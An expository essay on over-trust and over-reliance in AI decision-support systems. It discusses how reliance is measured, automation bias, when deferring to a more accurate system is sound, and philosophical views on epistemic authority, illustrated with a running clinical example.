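# Over-trust in AI decision support: following a system without checking it

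## What over-trust is and how it is measured

Over-trust in a decision support system is more trust than the system's reliability on the case at hand justifies. A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction, score or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Hospitals, courts, banks and personnel departments use such software. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces concern about over-trust to the computer-based decision aids of the 1980s, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. People also make the opposite error and reject advice that would have helped them. Researchers have to study both errors, because an intervention that makes people more suspicious of bad advice can also make them more suspicious of good advice.

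A doctor is seeing a 58-year-old man who has felt tired for a month. Software has compared his record with several million others, far more than any doctor could read, and her screen shows a 2 per cent risk of serious illness, marked "low". But he has just told her that he has been losing weight, which nobody had entered in his file. She can follow the score and send him home, or she can override it (make a final decision that departs from the system's recommendation) and order tests. She cannot tell from the screen whether the score is wrong for him.

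*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on the risks of machine learning in medicine, describes how such a consultation can go wrong. A busy clinician uses a usually reliable system on a patient unlike those in its training data. The system gives no warning and predicts a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and the clinician stops considering alternatives.

### Trust and reliance

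*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". This is the standard definition in the field. It requires vulnerability, so the question of trust does not arise when being wrong has no consequences. Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whatever the user feels about it.

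Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In the sequence they took from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The doctor may have read that the score did well in trials (a belief), feel confident in it (trust), mean to use it (an intention) and then follow it (reliance). The sequence can break at any step. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on a system, independently of how much they trust it.

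So trust and reliance can each occur without the other. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that classifies how likely a defendant is to reoffend, because of a bad experience with it. The judge may still base a sentence on its output because there is no alternative, or to pass on some of the responsibility. Similarly, a client may trust a financial adviser in general but not rely on a particular recommendation because they think it is a mistake.

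Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor guide to who will miss a machine's errors. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what the scale would predict. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances.

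Most researchers now measure behaviour instead. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both errors. The older names for these errors, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the people left working alongside the machine. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers forget how rare the condition is. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a disease, an alarm that misfires on 5 per cent of healthy patients will produce about fifty false alarms for every true case, and staff will learn to ignore it.

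Measuring over-trust by over-reliance can mislead, because over-reliance is identified only in hindsight, while over-trust depends on what the person could have known at the time. Suppose the score is right for 95 patients in 100 and nothing available to the doctor distinguishes the other five. If she follows it every time, she accepts wrong advice five times and so over-relies five times, but she never trusts the score more than its record warrants.

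### Automation bias, omission, commission and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output without checking it against other information. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

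*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants made both kinds of error. They made commission errors when they acted on clinically incorrect alerts, and omission errors when they missed dangerous prescriptions that had triggered no alert. When the alerts were correct, prescribing errors fell sharply. Decision support usually prevents some mistakes and contributes to others, as this software did, so simply trusting it less is not much of a remedy.

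For the doctor with the tired patient, the same missed diagnosis can be an error of commission or omission, depending on how the software reports risk. If it displays "low" and she sends a sick man home, she has made an error of commission by acting on a wrong output. If it only issues alerts for high-risk patients and she sends him home because there was no alert, she has made an error of omission.

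Complacency, a related term, means that a person stops watching the machine closely. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review in *AI & Society*, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, notes the dispute and then treats the terms as interchangeable. The distinction still has some practical use, because better evidence on the screen will not help a person who is not looking at it.

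### Blind reliance and tested deference

Blind reliance means following a system's output regardless of any evidence about whether it is right in this case. Mehrotra and colleagues quote the early researchers Knee and Schryver, who used the phrase for operators who accepted a machine's actions without question. Knee and Schryver thought that consistently good performance on tasks the operator did not fully understand would encourage blind reliance.

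However, someone who follows a system every time may still have checked how good it is. For example, two doctors at the same clinic might make identical decisions this month because both follow the risk score for every patient. One has never asked how good the score is. The other has compared last year's scores with what later happened to 400 of the clinic's own patients. She found that the score did better than she and her colleagues had, and she found no group of patients for whom it did worse. Then the clinic starts taking patients from a new district, and the score begins to miss illnesses among them. The doctor who checks the record will find this out and stop deferring to the score for those patients, while her colleague will keep following it.

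Lee and See use three terms that help describe the difference. Calibration is how well trust matches what the system can do, and they call trust that exceeds it over-trust. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's performance produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system all the time. Both doctors could have been perfectly calibrated before the new patients arrived, but the one who never checked would have been so by luck, because that doctor's trust lacks resolution and specificity.

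Researchers cannot tell from decisions made under steady conditions whether people follow a system blindly or because they have tested it. An experimenter has to change something, such as the system's accuracy or the evidence about it, and see whether people's behaviour changes. Lee and See report that in several studies some participants adjusted their trust substantially as the automation got better or worse, while others hardly adjusted it at all.

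Researchers also disagree about whether always following a system can be appropriate. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes one view, which judges reliance by its results. On this view, if a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and a person 50 per cent, always relying on the machine is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reject this view, arguing that people who accept everything from an accurate system are merely complying with it. The disagreement is partly about what "appropriate" means. The results-based view concerns which policy produces the most correct decisions, which depends on how accurate the person and the machine each are and on whether the person can spot the machine's errors. Raees and Papangelis are concerned with whether a person can tell good advice from bad. A doctor who has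 tested a system and defers to it has a good policy, but may be unable to tell whether its advice is right for a particular patient.

### Two ratios for counting reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the measure that many recent experiments use. The person makes a first judgement alone, then sees the advice, then makes a final decision. The measure counts only cases where the first judgement and the advice differ, because when they match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. For a question with two possible answers, this leaves two situations, each with its own ratio.

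*Relative AI reliance* = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the system right

*Relative self-reliance* = cases where the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the system wrong

Suppose a doctor records her own judgement on 100 patients before seeing the score. She and the score agree on 60 of them. On another 30 she is wrong and the score is right, and she switches in 24, so her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.8. On the remaining 10 she is right and the score is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. She has under-relied six times and over-relied six times, but when she and the score disagreed, she followed 60 per cent of the wrong advice and rejected only 20 per cent of the right advice.

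Someone who always switches to the system's advice scores 1 and 0, and someone who ignores it scores 0 and 1. Someone who decides by coin toss would score about 0.5 on each. The two ratios add up to 1 for anyone who switches at any fixed rate, regardless of the quality of the advice. The doctor's ratios add up to 1.2, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction formally. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and separates the loss from following too often or too rarely from the loss from difficulty telling cases apart. The second loss can occur even when a person follows at a sensible rate, if they follow in the wrong cases. The paper measures both losses against an ideal rational decision-maker who faces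 the same task.

Schemmer and colleagues first applied their ratios in an experiment that asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI adviser was right on 86 per cent of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Studies like this, which deliberately show participants some wrong advice and count how often they accept it, are called planted-error experiments. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 71.9 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues took the high second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it means that people switched in 28.1 per cent of the cases where switching was wrong, almost as often as the 29.6 per cent where it was right. This looks much more like a general reluctance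 to switch than an ability to tell right advice from wrong.

A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while their relative self-reliance barely changed. Their average trust in the AI, measured by questionnaire, was almost the same as in the group without highlighting, at 4.40 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

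The ratios do not show who makes the best decisions. In the worked example, the doctor ends up right on 28 of the 40 disputed patients, while someone who always followed the score would have been right on 30, because the score was right in most of the disagreements. If the score had been right on only 10 of the 40, always following it would have been much worse than the doctor's approach.

### What the measures miss

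Many studies count how often the final decision matches the advice, but this figure alone doesn't show over-trust. The doctor in the example ends up agreeing with the score on 90 patients out of 100 (the 60 where they agreed from the start, the 24 good switches and the 6 bad ones), but she would have agreed with it on 60 without seeing it. A yes-or-no question has eight possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer, and the agreement figure combines four that have little in common.

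| First judgement | System | Final decision | Agrees with system? | How the two ratios treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | yes | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | no | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | no | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | yes | correct switch |
| right | wrong | wrong | yes | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | no | correctly held firm |
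| right | right | wrong | no | left out |
| right | right | right | yes | left out |

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger set of measures on these eight patterns. Its influence index is the agreement between final decisions and the system, minus the agreement between first judgements and the system. The paper applies it to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and systems agreed on up to 81 per cent of cases, yet the highest influence index was 0.27, for X-rays. Clinicians reading MRI scans showed little sign of over-trust. When the advice was right and their first judgement was wrong, the odds of keeping that judgement were almost seven times the odds of switching to the right answer.

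Campagner and colleagues also object that each ratio uses only a fraction of the cases, which makes it statistically imprecise. This is a fair criticism, since the 0.4 in the worked example rests on ten patients and a standard 95 per cent interval around it runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. Their second objection, that the combined measure can only be 0 or 1, does not apply to the 2023 paper, which reports the two ratios as a pair. Schemmer and colleagues use a separate yes-or-no test for whether person and system together outperform either alone, and their hotel-review participants failed it.

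To tell whether the AI influenced a decision or the person would have made the same one anyway, a study needs to record the person's judgement before they see the AI's suggestion. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 did this. But asking for a first judgement changes the behaviour being studied. In an experiment described by Romeo and Conti, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were significantly more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In most clinics, the AI's score is already on the screen when the doctor opens the file, so experiments that ask for a judgement first may understate over-reliance in ordinary work.

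The ratios also require a known right answer, and preferably a choice between a few fixed options. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A doctor who first puts the risk at 10 per cent, sees a score of 30 per cent and settles on 25 per cent has a weight of advice of 0.75. This measure doesn't show whether the new estimate was more accurate.

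These measures don't fit conversations with a chatbot well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is often no single moment of decision, because the user asks, objects and asks again, and the system's wording shapes the question as well as the answer. A chatbot may argue for both options and recommend neither. If a user accepts a chatbot's argument but rejects its recommendation, it is unclear whether the user relied on it. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as those about careers or relationships, also have no agreed right answer.

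Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining over-reliance by outcomes instead, as relying on the system and not getting the result one wanted. This extends the idea to advice of any kind, but following excellent advice would then count as over-reliance if the person was unlucky, and lucky people could follow terrible advice without over-relying. They also suggest tracking whether people check sources, which seems more promising because people check before they know the result.

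Most measurements of over-trust come from people with little stake in the task. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used lay participants or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI.

### Whether over-trust explains automation bias

Romeo and Conti dispute that over-trust is enough to explain why people stop checking a machine. The traditional account is that people trust the machine too much or lack the attention to check it. Their review covered 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants and health care as the most common setting. Trust mattered throughout. In one dermatology study, it accounted for up to 24.1 per cent of the variation in how much people relied on the AI. That is a large share for a single attitude, but it leaves at least three quarters of the variation to other factors.

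Trust alone doesn't easily explain the results of some studies they cite. In one, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. In a financial game, participants who trusted the adviser in that situation followed it more, but those who were generally trusting followed it less. Other studies link over-reliance to time pressure, the effort of checking, lack of expertise and limited knowledge of AI. People with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those with extensive knowledge had the most balanced reliance.

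The review has weaknesses as evidence about causes. It describes its studies individually without pooling their results, and the tasks range from reading mammograms to choosing job candidates. The 35 studies most often measured automation bias by how often people agreed with incorrect recommendations. Unless people record their own judgement first, this measure also counts those who would have made the same mistake alone. Three of the studies found no general automation bias and suggested instead that people followed advice that fitted what they already believed. Still, the narrower claim that trust is only part of the explanation is well supported, most clearly by the radiologists, who were already sceptical of AI.

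## When following a more accurate system is the better policy

Telling people to be more sceptical of a system is bad advice if the system is more accurate than they are. Suppose a doctor uses software that is right more often than she is, and she sometimes overrides it on a hunch. Some of her overrides will turn out well, and she will probably remember those. But over many patients, she will make more mistakes than if she had always followed the software, unless she can tell when it is wrong.

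Paul Meehl's 1954 book compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas, and most comparisons since then have found formulas at least as accurate as clinicians. A common objection is that statistics describe groups, while each patient is an individual. Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Meehl disagreed. He later asked readers to imagine playing Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding one bullet and a revolver holding five. Nobody would be indifferent between the two guns, even though someone who fires once has no long run to average over.

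To justify overriding a patient's score, a doctor needs to know something about the patient that makes the score less reliable in that case, beyond the fact that every patient is an individual.

### What overriding costs

An AI might be right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question that a person gets right 75 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, then in 1,000 cases both will be right in 675, only the AI in 225, only the person in 75, and neither in 25. They disagree in 300 cases, and the AI is right in three quarters of those. A person who always keeps their own answer will therefore make 150 fewer correct decisions than one who always follows the AI.

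Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how far overriding can help in general. They proved that someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong can't expect to beat the AI by overriding it, provided that the AI does better than chance. For a yes-or-no question, that person's expected accuracy is:

*Final accuracy* = (share of advice followed × AI's accuracy) + (share overridden × AI's error rate)

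If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the person overrides a fifth of its advice at random, the final decisions will be right 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

Even someone who is good at spotting errors can usefully override an AI only a limited number of times. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time makes ten mistakes in 100 cases. A person who overrides it 20 times and catches all ten mistakes also overturns ten correct answers, so they too are right 90 per cent of the time. With more than 20 overrides, they are certain to do worse than the AI alone. If the person in the example, who is right 75 per cent of the time, always followed their own judgement, they would override the AI 30 times in 100, which is above that limit. For an AI that is right only 70 per cent of the time, the limit is 60 overrides in 100.

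Despite these results, the person may still be more likely to be right when the two disagree, depending on how accurate they are on the case at hand. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of nine to one of being right, and a person who is right 75 per cent of the time has odds of three to one, so the odds favour the AI by three to one when they disagree. But the same person might be right 97 per cent of the time on certain cases, which gives odds of about 32 to one. If they override the AI only on those cases, they will be right in about 78 per cent of those disagreements. This works only if their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, because a person can feel 97 per cent sure and be right less often than that.

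### Knowing where the system is weak

An accuracy of 90 per cent is an average, and the system may be much worse on some cases. Suppose it is right only 55 per cent of the time in one tenth of cases and about 94 per cent of the time in the rest, which keeps the average at 90. The person is still right 75 per cent of the time in both groups. In the weak tenth, the person alone is right in 33.75 per cent of cases and the AI alone in 13.75 per cent. When the two disagree there, the person is therefore right 71 per cent of the time.

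| Policy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always use one's own judgement | 75% |
| Use one's own judgement in a randomly chosen tenth of cases and follow the AI elsewhere | 88.5% |
| Always follow the AI | 90% |
| Use one's own judgement in the weak tenth and follow the AI elsewhere | 92% |

A person who decides one in ten cases alone can therefore raise accuracy by two points or lower it by one and a half, depending on which cases they choose. Accuracy stays the same if just under half of the cases they keep come from the weak group, and rises to 91.2 per cent if four in five do.

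Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish random from systematic errors. If a system's errors follow no detectable pattern, they argue, people should always follow either the system or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a related distinction between global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, and local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. The doctor needs to know the system's local reliability, but the accuracy figure in a product's brochure is usually closer to a measure of global reliability.

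But a weak spot justifies an override only if the person is more accurate than the system there. The system may do worse on that tenth of patients because they are the hardest cases. If the doctor is right only half the time on those patients, she should still follow a system that is right 55 per cent of the time.

A large weakness is fairly easy to detect once someone looks for it. In 40 cases from the weak group, the system would make about 18 errors, compared with two or three in 40 cases from elsewhere. But someone has to suspect which group to look at and find out what happened to those patients. If doctors order no tests whenever the score is low, many of the missed illnesses may not come to light for months.

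### What more data does not supply

Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override. A formula predicts a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic field. Any sensible forecaster who learned that he had just broken his leg would override the formula. More data on other cinema-goers would not have helped, because the professor's record did not include the broken leg.

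The example is persuasive because a broken leg is a definite fact that almost settles the question. Most facts people want to make an exception for are much less decisive. Meehl and his colleagues later warned that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions.

The weight loss of the tired 58-year-old falls in between. Suppose that weight loss is five times as common in tired men who are seriously ill as in tired men who are not. The score of 2 per cent corresponds to odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by five gives 10 to 98, or a risk of about 9 per cent. The doctor should take into account both what he has told her and the score, which is the main reason the estimate stays below 10 per cent. If the software had already used his weight loss to calculate the score, she should not adjust it, because she would be counting the same fact twice.

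Sometimes the record contains a fact but describes it wrongly. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a patient wrongly flagged for drug misuse by NarxCare, a program that scores people's use of prescription drugs. Her record listed drugs under her name that vets had prescribed for her pets, and asking her about them would have revealed more than collecting additional records.

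The labels a system learns from can also be wrong or measure the wrong thing. A program trained on past hiring decisions learns whom managers chose, not who would have done the job well. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues point out in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that large datasets carry biases from past decisions and from how people collected the data. More data of the same kind makes the system better at reproducing those biases. Accuracy tests that use the same labels will not reveal the problem. Durán gives the example of a neural network whose developers reported about 95 per cent accuracy at identifying criminals from their faces. Its accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test databases, and nothing in the program represented what makes someone a criminal.

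A large dataset also doesn't help much with cases unlike any in it. A face-recognition program that performs well on passport photographs may fail when people start wearing surgical masks. When the Covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought, programs that had predicted demand well quickly became unreliable. Users may see no sign of the problem, because the predictions still appear in the same format.

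Finally, data cannot determine how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a serious illness is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the doctor should order tests for any patient whose risk is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If missing it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 per cent. The tired patient's 2 per cent risk is below the first threshold and above the second. Whoever programmed the screen to mark 2 per cent as "low" had to choose a threshold, and a doctor who accepts the word "low" accepts that threshold as well as the estimate. She could disagree with the threshold and order the tests even if she thinks the estimate is excellent.

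### Over-reliance as neglect of base rates

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that much over-reliance is a case of base-rate neglect, a well-studied error in reasoning about probability. The base rate is how common an outcome is in general. People neglect it when they judge a particular case only by how striking the evidence is. In one example the researchers take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a recruiter reads an impressive CV and predicts that the candidate will stay for three years, without asking how many managers in that field stay that long.

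They treat a system's output as evidence that the user should combine with the base rate using Bayes' rule. The result also depends on the system's recall (the share of true cases it identifies) and its false-positive rate (the share of other cases it wrongly identifies as true).

*Chance that a positive prediction is right* = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

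Suppose a program predicts which managers will stay for three years, with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, and that 20 per cent of managers stay that long. Out of 1,000 candidates, it will correctly pick 180 of the 200 who would stay and wrongly pick 80 of the 800 who would leave, so a candidate it picks has a 69 per cent chance of staying. A recruiter who takes "catches 90 per cent" to mean that this candidate has a 90 per cent chance of staying is reasoning as if half of all managers stayed.

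Because this account is based on how people reason, it can be applied without knowing the right answer, even when a decision's results appear years later or never. However, it is a theoretical proposal, and the paper does not test whether the people who accept wrong advice are the ones who neglect base rates.

It also covers less than it may seem to. Base-rate neglect can make people trust a system too little. If 80 per cent of managers stayed, a positive prediction from the same program would be right 97 per cent of the time, but the recruiter would assume 90 per cent. Many systems report a probability that already reflects how common the outcome was in their training data, so a user who combined that figure with the same base rate would count the base rate twice. The doctor with the tired patient has a different problem. Her score already works much like a base rate, and she risks neglecting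 the new evidence from the man in front of her.

### When the person and the system agree

Agreement between two judges is reassuring if they make different mistakes. The 90 per cent AI and the 75 per cent person make independent errors, so they agree in 700 cases out of 1,000 and are both right in 675 of those. When they agree, they are therefore right 96 per cent of the time, which is better than either alone.

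The reassurance is weaker if they tend to be wrong on the same cases. In the table, their accuracies stay at 90 and 75 per cent, and only how often both are wrong changes.

| Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of cases (independent errors) | 70% | 96% | 75% |
| 6% of cases | 77% | 92% | 83% |
| 10% of cases (the person shares all the AI's errors) | 85% | 88% | 100% |

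In the bottom row, an answer that the person and the AI agree on is slightly less likely to be right than the AI's advice taken on its own. The person makes every mistake the AI makes and some of their own, so they can never correct it. A hospital that saw the two agree in 85 per cent of cases might conclude that human review was working well, even though the reviewer was adding nothing.

A doctor and a program are likely to share some errors. Both may be working from the same blurred scan or incomplete file. The program may have learned from diagnoses made by doctors who trained where the doctor did. And if she sees the program's score before making up her own mind, her agreement is partly due to the score's influence.

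The same problem arises when researchers compare computer models. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) discusses robustness analysis, which checks whether several models of the same thing produce the same result. Agreement is weak evidence unless the models differ in structure, so rerunning one model with slightly different settings is not enough. By the same reasoning, a second opinion on the tired patient is more useful from a colleague who examines him than from one who rereads his file.

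### When a check is worth its cost

People can't check everything, and a system that saves no time because users redo all its work has lost much of its point. Checking a piece of advice is worthwhile when:

*chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss from the error > cost of the check*

Suppose the advice has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and an uncaught error costs 10,000 pounds. A check that costs 50 pounds and catches half of such errors is worth making, because its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 100 pounds. It would not be worth making if the chance of error were below 1 per cent, or if the check caught fewer than a quarter of errors.

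The doctor's choice has the same structure. If she follows the score and sends the tired man home, the chance that she is making a mistake is 2 per cent, which with the same costs is enough to make a 50-pound test worth ordering. Taking his weight loss into account raises that chance to about 9 per cent and the test's expected benefit to roughly 460 pounds.

It is easy to overlook how likely a check is to catch an error. Rereading a score to see whether it is plausible takes little effort, but it may catch almost nothing, especially if the reader would have made the same mistake. If a quick look catches one error in 50, its expected benefit in the first example is 4 pounds, which is less than the cost of ten minutes of a well-paid professional's time.

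The simple rule leaves out the harm that checks can do by leading people to reject correct advice. In the example, 98 per cent of the advice is right. If the check leads the user to overturn just 1 per cent of that correct advice, and each such mistake also costs 10,000 pounds, the expected loss is 98 pounds, which cancels almost all of the 100-pound benefit. If each mistake costs only 200 pounds, because it leads to an unnecessary appointment, the expected loss is about 2 pounds and the check is still worthwhile. A doctor therefore needs much less evidence to override the system in the cautious direction, by ordering a test it does not recommend, than in the risky direction, by cancelling a test it does recommend.

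A check may be worth more than the rule implies, because it also provides information about the system. A clinic that follows up a sample of its low-risk patients may find a group for which the risk score fails, which would benefit every later patient in that group. A check that isn't worth 50 pounds for one patient may therefore be worth it as part of an audit.

### Whether a reliable verdict should replace one's own reasons

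Accuracy and cost are a good guide to which policy produces the best decisions. Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with their own reasons once they have a more reliable verdict, and whether following that verdict can be a failure even when it is usually right.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave one influential answer in his work on political authority. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator weighs the reasons on both sides, and the decision is then supposed to replace those reasons. If the parties weighed them again alongside the decision, they would count them twice, and going to an arbitrator would have been pointless. Raz called a reason that replaces others in this way, as the decision does, pre-emptive.

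Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, which is about authority over what is true. In a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, she says an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" on the question, so a person should not keep weighing those reasons alongside it. She argues that this is justified when a person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to beliefs that survive their own reflection than working the matter out themselves. She allows that instruments such as thermometers and satellite navigation systems can be authorities in this sense, so there is no obvious reason to exclude a risk score.

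Someone who always follows an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time will also be right 90 per cent of the time. People who sometimes let their own reasons decide instead will usually be right less often. Their reasons may be good, but if they can't tell when those reasons are better than the AI's, using them makes the results worse.

Critics object that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict discards information. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that pre-emption gives problematic results, for example when a person and an authority already agree. If the doctor and the AI independently reach the same answer, it is right 96 per cent of the time. But a doctor who replaced her reasons with the AI's verdict should be only 90 per cent confident, because she could rely only on the AI's record. The rival view is that people should weigh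 an authority's verdict, which is often very strong evidence, with the rest of their evidence.

A defender of pre-emption could reply that the extra confidence rarely changes what the doctor does, since she would give the same treatment whether she was 90 or 96 per cent confident. They could also say that a verdict replaces only the reasons it was based on. The software's verdict was based on the patient's age and blood results, so she should not weigh those again, but she can still consider his weight loss, which was not part of the software's data. This second reply makes the theory more plausible but also more like its rival, because the doctor now has to work out which of her reasons the system has already used, and she may have no way to do that with a learned model. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) surveys the dispute and discusses what duties people would still have towards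 better-informed sources if they rejected pre-emption.

Even if a verdict can replace someone's reasons, they need grounds for thinking it reliable, and most users cannot follow how a complex program reached its output. Durán and Formanek argue that they don't have to. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They apply this to computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for any person to inspect. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and can establish its reliability from outside, in four ways:

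- verification that the program correctly solves the underlying mathematical model, and validation of its results against the real world;
- robustness analysis across different models;
- the history of successes and failures of similar methods;
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge as rather weak support on its own, and verification and validation as much stronger. Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process behind their belief is reliable, but Durán and Formanek add that anyone who relies on a test of the program must be able to give reasons for thinking the test is reliable. A doctor who follows a score because everyone at the clinic does would fail this requirement, while a doctor who has compared last year's scores with what happened to 400 patients could meet it.

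Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, as an alternative to the view that trust requires transparency about how a program works. The extension is not entirely straightforward, because many simulations implement equations that scientists already understand, and programmers can check the code against them. A program that learned to predict cancer from patient records has no such equations, so the case for trusting it depends much more on validation and track record, the methods most vulnerable to bad labels and changing circumstances.

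The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection, that a few terrible errors can undermine a system's claim to reliability even if they are too rare to affect its accuracy. For example, a program might almost always identify the right suspect but once place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Durán replies that the response should depend on the source of the error. If the error recurs in independent runs under similar conditions, it is probably systematic, and users should trust the program only in conditions where it has proved reliable, such as when faces are unmasked. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck, and users can keep their overall assessment of the program.

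The test is less useful for software that always gives the same score for the same record, because every error will recur on a second run. Clinics would have to look for the same error in similar patients instead. Humphreys's objection is also weaker when errors are weighted by the harm they cause. A system can be reliable enough to choose which patients to see first but not to decide, without a check, who goes home.

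Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that deference can be wrong for reasons beyond accuracy. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which people fail to look at evidence against the system's output, from strong automation bias, in which they look at the evidence and follow the system anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence. They mainly criticize the strong form, which they describe as treating the system as more authoritative than oneself simply because of what it is. They accept that deference may be rational when a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task that people cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable time. They also set aside deference under institutional pressure. In one survey, for example, Canadian judges and lawyers doubted tools like COMPAS but preferred to use them because doing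 so reduced their own professional risk.

Part of their case is that deferring to a system can undermine a person's agency. They describe a radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. He sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both established warning signs. He concludes that it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because he thinks the system knows better. They argue that he has acted against his own judgement and so has not governed his own action. They also worry that working under systems presumed to know better, in institutions that demand a justification for every disagreement, gradually weakens people's sense that they are entitled to decide.

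The obvious reply is that he has followed his own judgement, because once he takes the system's record into account, he judges that the nodule is probably benign. Jovchevski and colleagues accept much of this. They grant that someone can reasonably think a particular output looks wrong and still regard the system as more reliable than themselves, and that one error need not change their mind. But they add that the person must be able to revise that trust, and that someone who keeps deferring as errors accumulate is no longer exercising this ability properly. They and the reliabilists have little to disagree about here, since a person whose trust never responds to errors is relying on the system blindly.

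Their example of a loan officer also counts less against deference than it first appears to. The officer thinks a small-business applicant with irregular income is creditworthy, but isn't confident. The AI rates the applicant as high-risk. He knows that its data under-represent gig workers, but he defers because it has generally been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues call this biased if the decision proves wrong. An advocate of following the more accurate system would also criticise him, whatever the outcome, because he had a specific reason to suspect that this applicant was in the tenth of cases where the system is weak. To justify overriding it, he would still need some evidence that his own judgement of gig workers was better.

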